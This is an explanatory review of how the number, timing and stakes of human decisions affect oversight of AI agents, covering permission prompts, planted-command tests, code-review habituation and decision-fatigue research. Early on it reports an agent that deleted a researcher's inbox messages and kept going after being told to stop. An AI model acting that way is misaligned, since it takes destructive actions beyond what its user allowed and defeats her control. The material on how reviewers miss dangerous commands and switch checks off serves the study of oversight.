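# How the number, timing and stakes of human decisions affect oversight of AI systems

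## What counts as a decision point, and how can review be measured?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence as a deliberate activity in which someone has the task of monitoring an AI system and intervening. It treats oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Psychologists and engineers had studied related problems for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. People in ordinary offices now face the task too, because they use AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out many-step work for a person and edit files, run commands, send messages or spend money in the process.

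A decision point is a moment at which a person can approve, change or stop what an AI system does or has done. An overseer is a person whose job includes deciding whether to do so. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to a decision process does not inherently lead to better outcomes. Outcomes may depend heavily on how many decisions the overseer faces, when they come and how much is at stake in each. Testing this requires defining what counts as a decision and what counts as deciding well.

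### One coding agent, one working day

A developer might use Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, to change how a web shop stores its customers' addresses. This example is invented, but the controls in it are real, and the manual page *Permission modes* describes most of them.

Her first decisions come before the agent has done anything. She can write standing rules that allow a kind of action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask. For example, she might let it run the test suite at any time but forbid it to open the file containing the passwords. According to Anthropic's manual, the software enforces these rules, whereas an instruction typed into the conversation only influences what the model tries to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before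 acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop, so the instruction had not given the researcher the decision point she thought she had.

A standing rule is a single decision that can cover thousands of later actions. By June 2026, about 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and many of these rules were broad enough to let any Python script run. People can also use rules to postpone decisions. Yan had 35 participants without a software background set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them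 later, one at a time.

The developer next reviews the agent's plan. In plan mode, the agent reads the code and writes down what it intends to do, and it normally edits nothing until she approves. Her answer also determines how many decisions she will face for the rest of the day, because she can approve the plan and either let the agent work with few interruptions or review every edit.

A permission prompt is a request that an agent shows a person before it takes one action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a user gets one for most file edits, shell commands and network connections. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second model checks the agent's actions in the user's place, and prompts are rare unless one of the user's own rules forces them. The user can switch between modes while working.

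In the afternoon the change is ready and she reads the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old files with the new ones. The edits have not reached any customer yet, so rejecting them would mean little more than some rework. The diff shows how the code changed but not what else the agent did along the way, such as reading a secret or deleting data elsewhere.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about both reviewing generated code and approving actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages are not very reliable, but they give no reason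 to assume that developers who review code carefully also review approval prompts carefully.

The last decision point may come days later, when a colleague from the security team reviews a sample of the agent's logs. That is too late to prevent an action, but the colleague can still have any damage repaired or change the rule that allowed the action. Only 20% of respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing agent actions.

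Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found a similar range of habits when they interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Some practitioners set limits in advance, some follow the agent as it works, and some review the result afterwards. The same person switches between these habits depending on the task's risk and the time available.

### A hospital and a training run

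Decision points can look quite different outside software. Gaube and colleagues describe an AI tool that searches CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The radiologist also looks at the scan and can override the tool for that patient. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance, and a committee can restrict its use to certain groups of patients. The radiologist has a large advantage over the developer at her prompt because she can see the same evidence as the tool. But she has less freedom to deliberate, because a delayed diagnosis is one of the harms she is there to prevent.

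People also make decisions about AI systems before anyone uses them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, raters compare two answers a model gave to the same question and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Each comparison is a decision point only in a loose sense, because it slightly changes what the system will later do but doesn't approve or stop anything. If raters tend to prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the chatbot may learn to sound confident when it is wrong, even though no single comparison does noticeable damage.

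The developer at a permission prompt and the radiologist with a scan practise first-degree oversight, meaning that the outcome of the individual case depends on their judgement. The log auditor and the safety officer practise second-degree oversight. They usually look at a decision after the fact, then correct it or change the system that produced it. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar line between a real-time layer, where people override single outputs, and systemic and compliance layers, where people watch patterns over days or weeks and may have the system retrained or enforce the rules that apply to it. One person can do both jobs, as when a radiologist corrects a report and then tells the developers that the same mistake keeps recurring. The two jobs require different evidence, because someone judging one action has to know what it will do, while someone judging the system needs enough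 cases to tell a pattern from chance.

### Number, timing and stakes

The decision points a person faces vary in number, timing and stakes, meaning the loss if a wrong decision goes through. A decision can come before, during or after the AI's work, and early or late in the overseer's own session, such as at the third prompt of the morning or the ninetieth. Monitoring may be continuous, scheduled or triggered by an event. The loss to the overseer may be much smaller than the loss to everyone affected. For example, a developer who approves a command without checking it properly may be embarrassed if it leaks customer data, but the customers have their information exposed.

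In real products, the number, timing and stakes of decisions vary together, so it is hard to tell which one causes a difference in behavior. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code turn down 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts. The cause of this gap is unclear. People may be more careful when they make fewer decisions, but plans also come at a different moment, commit the agent to far more work, and are written in readable prose, while a prompt may show one cryptic line. Users may also reject a plan because they want something else built, not because they see a danger. To isolate the effect of number, an experimenter would have to show people the same items with the same consequences and vary only how many came before.

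### Depth of review and quality of review

Depth is how much reviewing a person does, measured by the time she spends, the information she opens and the comments she leaves. Quality is how many errors she catches and how many harmless items she wrongly stops. Because depth is easier to record, studies often report only depth, and readers have to infer quality.

The inference can fail in both directions. Salerno and colleagues cite work by Gao and others, which found that pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) written with the help of AI were merged faster and drew fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone. This pattern could reflect shallower review or simpler changes, and it doesn't show whether more bugs got through.

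Long scrutiny may achieve nothing if the screen does not show what matters. Approval prompts usually display a command but not its effect on the user's files, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts this fault as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analyses. One of its examples is the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, and a developer could not learn what that is by studying the line for longer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products that ask only whether to allow an action, others that explain why a command is risky, and others that display the full change to a file. A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends partly on what the screen shows.

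Four rates help measure the quality of review. The error rate is the share of reviewed items that are wrong or dangerous. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous items that the reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that she stops or sends for review. The approval rate is the share of all items that she lets through.

A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer can catch every error by blocking every action. In Yan's experiment, participants supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, of which 11 belonged to the assigned task and 7 went beyond it. Yan handles the problem well by reporting both the share of overreaching actions blocked and the share of required actions completed. Yan reports prompt counts and time spent separately, as measures of burden.

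### Why the approval rate does not measure quality

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and instruments distinguish signals from noise, explains how these rates are related. Gaube and colleagues apply it to people who monitor AI, as do Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks, which can be pictured as a number. Dangerous items score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, both follow bell curves of equal width. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the reviewer cannot tell dangerous items from harmless ones,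 and the higher the value, the better she can. Her decisions also depend on her threshold, which is how suspicious an item must look before she stops it.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, to a reviewer with a d′ of 2. If she sets her threshold halfway between the average harmless action and the average dangerous one, she catches 84% of the dangerous actions and stops 16% of the harmless ones. If she is more lenient and sets it 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless action, she catches 37% and stops 1%, even though her ability to tell the two apart is the same. The table compares both cases with a perfect reviewer and with someone who rejects 1% of actions at random without reading them.

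| Reviewer | Dangerous actions caught (of 10) | Harmless actions stopped (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| d′ = 2, middling threshold | 8.4 | 157 | 83% |
| d′ = 2, lenient threshold | 3.7 | 10 | 99% |
| Rejects 1% at random | 0.1 | 10 | 99% |

Three of the four approve 99% of everything, and between them they catch all of the dangerous actions, about a third of them, and next to none. The algebra shows why:

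approval rate = 1 − (error rate × catch rate) − ((1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate)

If 1% of the items under review are errors, catching every one lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point, so nearly all the variation in that rate comes from false alarms. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is equally consistent with attentive users reviewing a very safe agent and with users clicking without reading.

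Overall accuracy is no better as a measure. The middling reviewer judges 84% of the actions correctly and the lenient one 98%, although the lenient one lets through four times as many dangerous actions. A reviewer who approved everything would score 99%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that when studies of AI-assisted decisions report accuracy and agreement with the AI, those measures cannot show whether a design has shifted people's thresholds.

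A lenient threshold can be the right choice. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best setting depends on how common the targets are, on d′ and on how good or bad each outcome is. In the example, moving from the lenient threshold to the middling one catches 4.7 more dangerous actions but also stops 147 more harmless ones, so the stricter setting is better only if one missed danger does more harm than about 31 needless stops. That is clearly true of a command that could wipe a production database, but probably not of one that might overwrite a scratch file.

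The d′ value of 2 is a plausible assumption, chosen for round numbers. Yan's participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and completed 94.1% of the required actions, and the same formulas give a d′ of roughly 1.8 for those averages. However, 7 of the 18 actions they reviewed were bad, a much higher proportion than most overseers will see, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

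The theory is most useful when a catch rate falls, because a fall can have two causes. A reviewer who has become more lenient will also raise fewer false alarms. If her false alarms stay level or increase while she catches less, she has become worse at telling the items apart, perhaps because she has stopped reading them. To distinguish these causes, a researcher must know which items were dangerous, and in everyday use nobody does. Researchers therefore plant errors, as Anthropic did when it had a single prompt in each tester's session replaced with a plainly dangerous command. One planted command per person gives a catch rate for the group but doesn't measure false alarms, so it can't distinguish a lenient reviewer from an inattentive one.

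## Do people check AI decisions less carefully as they review more of them?

The planted-command experiment is the most direct test of this question. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command.

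Testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved, and its catch rate stayed flat regardless of session length. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

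### Did the testers really get worse?

The overall figure of 13.6% has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that the testers may have had little reason to care. They were not working on their own code, and may have decided that a command to wipe a throwaway environment was not worth stopping. Developers protecting their own projects might do better. They might also do worse, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and may have been more careful than usual. But the environment was equally artificial throughout each session, so this casts more doubt on the overall figure than on the drop from 17% to 5%.

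The drop has a different weakness: each tester saw only one planted command, so Anthropic could not observe any individual getting worse. It compared people who met the command early with people who met it late, and its post doesn't include how the moment was chosen. If the choice was random, the two groups should be similar and the drop is good evidence. If the command appeared after a fixed number of minutes, the testers who had passed 50 prompts would include more people who click quickly, and they may have read just as little at the start. Even if the position was random, testers who met the command later had also worked longer, so boredom or tiredness could have lowered the catch rate, rather than the number of prompts itself. The post also omits the size of the two groups, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap unless only a few dozen testers got past 50 prompts.

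Testers late in a session stopped a plainly dangerous command about 5% of the time. Their false-alarm rate is unknown, so the nearest comparison is with ordinary Claude Code users, who turn down about 3% of permission prompts for all reasons combined. The testers' rate is hardly higher, though the comparison is rough because these are different people doing different work. Still, anyone who read the command should have found it suspicious, so the 5% suggests that most of the late testers either didn't read the prompt or didn't care what it would do.

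Anthropic published the results a week before the new default took effect, in a post that argued for the change. The post does not include the commands or the data for individual sessions. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, commented the next day that "confirmation fatigue is real" and accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval. He asked for more independent confirmation of a separate claim in the post, about attacks on the agent. Nobody has yet published a replication of the experiment.

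### Users who remove the prompts

Anthropic's figure of 97% for approved permission prompts is higher than the 93% in its post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026. The difference is weak evidence that users increasingly approve prompts out of habit. Neither post explains how Anthropic drew its sample, and the agent may have been proposing fewer bad commands by August. The set of people who still see prompts also keeps changing, because many users have found ways to avoid them.

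In June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule that let the agent run anything in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode, which turns off the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic says one customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because "permission fatigue" was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

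A large number of approval prompts can weaken oversight even if nobody's attention declines, because people respond by switching the prompts off. A developer who does this catches nothing, just like one who approves a hundred prompts without reading them, but at least knows that nobody is checking. The statistics don't prove that developers write broad approval rules because they get too many prompts, however. Someone may write such a rule on her first day because she trusts the agent, or because she runs it in an isolated environment where it can do little damage.

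Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) suggests a more favorable reading of the same behavior. Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its models through their programming interface. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

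That may be right for many of them, but there are other explanations. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing. Once she turns approvals off, she has to interrupt it, so she would interrupt more often even if she paid no more attention than before. Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the shift may be people adjusting the settings as they learned to use the product. The sample covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These were unusually heavy users, and people who disliked working this way may have stopped before reaching that point. Nobody planted errors in these sessions, so we can't tell from the figures whether users interrupted when they needed to.

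### Why do people reject so many more plans than prompts?

Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. Differences in frequency or stakes could explain this gap, but it could be just as large if people read both with equal care. A plan gives the user a whole design to disagree with, while she is unlikely to have strong views on a command that lists the files in a folder.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real people's sessions with coding agents, gives another reason to doubt that frequency explains everything. Users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. Much more often, they let it finish and then sent a correction. They could do this after every turn and did it after roughly 46% of their instructions. The rate was still nearly half when they relied on the agent to write all the code. People evidently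 don't become passive just because they have to respond often, at least when they can see a result and know what they wanted. They might still miss a leaked password, since a leak need not affect the result they see.

### Code review over several months

People may change over months of reviewing the same kind of work, not only over the hours of a coding session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether the same people became more approving of pull requests from AI agents as they gained experience. They used 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. The pull requests came from public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, over about seven months of 2025.

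On average, people checked less carefully as they reviewed more. Yu and colleagues divided GitHub reviews into ten equal groups by how many reviews each person had already done. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The approval rates look low because reviewers on GitHub can also request changes or only leave comments. The share of reviews that neither approved nor requested changes must have fallen from about 61% to 52%. Because those reviews didn't demand changes either, approval in this study is a narrower category than letting an item through.

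Yu and colleagues found a smaller effect when they split each person's reviews at the midpoint, with approval rising from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. This comparison is safer than the one by decile because it is unclear from the paper whether the deciles divide each reviewer's own history or the pooled count of reviews. If they divide the pooled count, the last decile consists only of very active reviewers, who may differ from the rest. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

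The reviewers also wrote less. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words fell by 28%. The median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this is mostly waiting time and doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code deserved more trust. They may have approved pull requests to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have habituated, meaning that their response weakened because pull requests kept arriving and nothing bad seemed to follow. Yu and colleagues favor habituation under a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had only become more trusting would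 have approved more while inspecting as closely as before.

A rise in approvals alongside a fall in comments is weak evidence that reviewers are becoming careless. A comment usually records a problem the reviewer found, so better code attracts fewer comments from a reviewer who reads just as carefully. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would also be sensible to spend less time on its code. Better code or justified trust would produce much the same correlation.

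The approval formula from the previous section shows that better code alone could explain the whole rise in approvals between the earlier and later halves. Suppose a reviewer withholds approval from 90% of pull requests that contain a fault and from 40% of those that don't. If 60% of the agent's pull requests are faulty, she approves 30% of all its pull requests. If the faulty share falls to 46%, she approves 37%, even though she reviews no differently. The fault and withholding rates are invented, but all four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

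They did run several checks, which narrow the possibilities somewhat:

- Agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply getting shorter pieces of code. Size reveals little about whether the code was right.
- In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those that people had written in the same projects. By June the rate for people's pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, and by July the rate for agents' had risen to 41.7%. A general slide into leniency would have raised both. But reviewers would diverge in this way if they had habituated to agents in particular, and also if the agents had improved.
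- Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by 9 to 10 percentage points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. Yu and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the change lay in the reviewers. There were only 75 combinations of reviewer and agent to go on, though, and competing products may well have improved together. In the larger sample the rises differed widely, and only Copilot's was clearly above zero.
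- A separate statistical model for each reviewer linked approval to experience more than to the date. Since a person's experience and the date always increase together, and the typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, such a model can't separate them reliably.

Backlog is the explanation with the least support. Longer waits were only very weakly associated with approval, and the link could be due to chance. The data can't be used to tell whether trust or habituation is the better explanation. That would require a record of which pull requests were faulty.

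Other studies of pull requests give mixed evidence. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without any review fell over time, whereas habituation should have made it rise. Projects that did skip reviews let through 69% of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of their bug fixes, while the rates for human-written changes ranged from about 8% to 14%. People seem to have been deciding where a review was worth the effort. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than those from people. This is compatible with the decline that Yu and colleagues observed, because agents' code can attract many comments overall even if each reviewer leaves fewer over time.

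*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and that rate barely changed from early 2024 onwards. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Review rates were lowest for a group of heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators. Human review of their work fell from around 50% to below 30%, or to 40% counting only projects that were active throughout. Their work was already reviewed less than other people's before coding agents were in use, so the agents can explain only part of the difference.

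### What happens when the load on reviewers doubles?

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked his engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks the company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average.

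| Measure at the company | Earlier level | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month both before and after the workload increased, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have had a fixed capacity for careful reviewing and to have simply approved anything beyond it.

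This differs from the decline that Anthropic reported within a session, where the worry is that reading fifty prompts makes a person worse at reading the next one. At this company, even a fresh reviewer would have had the same trouble, because reviewing time hadn't kept up with the number of pull requests or with their median size, which had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

Reviewers also didn't seem to check AI-written code less carefully than other code. He et al. compared pull requests labelled as AI with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, the labelled pull requests were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. If reviewers had habituated to AI-written code in particular, we would expect fewer comments and faster merging. However,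 the company chose which pull requests to label, so the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality as review became thinner. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate stayed nearly flat, but it is a kind of approval rate and therefore weak evidence of how many errors reviewers catch, particularly at a company that was changing its approval process.

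The flat figures are the best evidence against alarm, but they don't rule out a problem. Human comments may have prevented few serious bugs to begin with, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer did. Some damage may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues describe their measures as short-horizon proxies that miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. For example, people won't undo a change because of a security hole they haven't found. The study provides strong evidence about how people allocate their attention, but little about whether the company's reviewers caught a smaller share of errors.

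### Reviewers who learn what they missed

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people learned whether they had approved something bad, which rarely happens in most of these settings. Thirty-six people used an AI coding agent to complete six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, faulty code that visibly failed an automatic test for another, and code with a silent defect for the third, meaning that it passed the test but broke one of the stated requirements. The order varied between participants. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had really done.

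Participants found and fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. The catch rate nearly doubled as people reviewed more, the reverse of what Anthropic reported, but the setups were very different. Participants here did six tasks and received feedback on their performance halfway through, whereas Anthropic's reviewed fifty prompts without feedback. The feedback probably explains much of the improvement. One participant who had failed a task without realizing it recalled thinking "there might be a trap in the questions" and checking more thoroughly afterwards. Practice with the tasks may also have helped. The experiment can't separate the two effects because no group did both rounds without feedback. The paper also doesn't report how often people wrongly suspected correct code, which someone expecting a trap might do.

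The amount of checking hardly changed. In both rounds, about 92% of the attempts at a task with a silent defect included some check beyond the compulsory test. The checks became better targeted, and people understood the results better. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. In 5 of the 71 attempts, participants produced evidence of a defect but failed to recognize it.

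After 79% of the misses with a valid rating, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing the first-round results did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Participants who said they often used AI agents resolved silent defects about as well as those who seldom did. This does not support the idea that long experience with agents makes reviewers less skilled, but a sample of 36 people describing their own habits is too small to rule it out.

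The outcome of the previous task also seemed to matter. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. It looks as if a failure made people alert and a single success was enough to reassure them. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held with 12 other AI users before the experiment, one described a similar effect, saying that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it".

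However, the comparison rests on very few people, because the 11 cases with a correct task in between came from only six participants. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, with the share of defects resolved per task ranging from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive and say that a larger study should vary the timing of warnings independently. If a larger study confirms the difference, the number of harmless cases since the last visible error may affect a reviewer more than the total number she has reviewed.

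## Does making many decisions wear judgement down?

Decision fatigue is the claimed decline in the quality of people's decisions after they have made many effortful ones. If it is real and large, a reviewer should catch a smaller share of problems as the working day goes on, even when she cares about every item and has all the information she needs. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) breaks the idea into three steps. First, hard decisions take mental effort, because a person has to gather information and weigh the options. Second, prolonged effort feels unpleasant. Third, to avoid more of it, people look at less information and fall back on a default, such as the choice they usually make or the one that seems safest.

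The easiest option depends on the job. For a parole judge it may be to deny parole, while for a developer at a permission prompt it is to approve. Decision fatigue therefore doesn't predict leniency or strictness in general, and researchers testing it have to identify the easiest option before looking at the data.

### A resource that runs out, or a cost that rises?

The older account is ego depletion, a theory that the psychologist Roy Baumeister and others introduced in 1998. In this theory, self-control works like a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a newer account, people weigh the effort a task takes against what they expect to gain. A tired reviewer can then still examine a command closely, but she needs a better reason to do so. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) describes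 a general move from the first account towards explanations based on motivation and attention, after several attempts to replicate ego depletion failed.

Andersson and colleagues express the newer account through rational inattention theory, a branch of economics about how much information is worth acquiring before a choice. For a reviewer who can either stop an item or let it through, the theory gives:

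odds of stopping an item = usual odds of stopping × e^(v/λ)

Here v is how much better it is to stop this item than to let it through, and λ is how much effort it takes to get information. Suppose a reviewer usually stops 3% of items, and v is 5 for a certain dangerous command. If λ is 1, she stops such commands 82% of the time. If fatigue doubles λ to 2, she stops them only 27% of the time. The numbers are invented, and the full theory would let her usual rate change too, but they illustrate how a reviewer relies more on habit and less on the item in front of her when information takes more effort to get.

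### The parole judges

The most famous evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, for about six minutes each, and two food breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor started at about 65%, fell to nearly zero by the end of a session, and returned to about 65% after the break.

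Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who had made many rulings defaulted to the status quo by refusing requests. Refusals seemed to take less work. They took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favorable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long. When the analysis included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases had a significant effect. This is weak evidence that deciding tires judges more than the passage of time does, because the two measures rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

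Even taken at face value, the study doesn't show that judges decided worse late in a session. Nobody knows which prisoners should have been released, so the early rulings may have been too lenient.

The comparison also works only if the cases at the end of a session are like those at the start. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because the order depended mostly on when each prisoner's attorney arrived, and the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. For *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed attorneys, a parole judge and other people involved in the hearings, and concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without an attorney usually went last in a session, and they succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one.

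Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation, though they didn't report whether it became smaller. Representation can't explain the whole pattern. Even if every session had opened with only represented prisoners and closed with only unrepresented ones, their average success rates would produce a fall from 35% to 15%, much less than the observed fall from 65% to nearly zero.

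Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never gets tired and found another explanation. The judge has a rough time limit for each session and takes her break early if she expects the next case to overrun it. Because favorable rulings take longer, she postpones more of them. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favorable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavorable ones. Favorable cases make up 36% of all simulated cases, but they would make up only about 13% of those short enough to start at that point. The postponed cases then open the next session, which produces the jump in favorable rulings after the break.

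The simulated judge needs to know roughly how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say the real judges had no details in advance. Glöckner answers that they might have been able to estimate this from the amount of paperwork or the presence of an attorney. When he removed the simulated judge's foresight, the artifact disappeared from the basic simulation. A smaller decline of roughly 15% returned when he also let similar rulings cluster and dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph. His explanation is therefore possible, but it depends on whether the real judges could estimate the length of the next case, which neither side has established.

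The size of the effect is a further reason for doubt. Glöckner converts a fall from 65% to 5% into a standardized difference (d) of 1.96, which means the two averages are almost two standard deviations apart. That is more than twice the usual benchmark for a large effect. Lakens (2017), in *impossibly hungry judges*, argues that the effect is too large to be psychological. Andersson and colleagues mention a later, still unpublished replication that found a weaker effect. The judges may well have become somewhat harsher during a session, but the original figures don't reliably show by how much.

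### Two large tests of ego depletion

Experimenters can randomly assign people to a tiring task, which avoids the problem of case order. In 2016 a team led by the psychologist Martin Hagger published a test of depletion by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants. Glöckner reports that the effect was d = 0.04, not significantly different from zero. Defenders of the theory objected that the test had used tasks uncommon in earlier depletion research.

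In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tried to meet that objection by asking experts in the field to propose the tasks. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people. In 20 of them, participants crossed out the letter "e" in a text under instructions that differed between the groups, and researchers then measured how long they persisted at unsolvable geometric puzzles. In the other 16, participants wrote a story with or without difficult restrictions, then answered questions that they could not solve by a fixed method or by recalling a fact.

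The planned analysis found a nonsignificant effect of d = 0.06. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the depleted group would do worse about 52% of the time. For an effect as large as the one in the parole study, the figure would be about 92%. Vohs and colleagues also found that their results were four times as likely if depletion had no effect as if it had an effect of around d = 0.30.

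The results still leave a little room for a small effect. The planned analysis excluded 30% of participants, for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, and it seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue. But these analyses were exploratory, and an effect of 0.08 is tiny.

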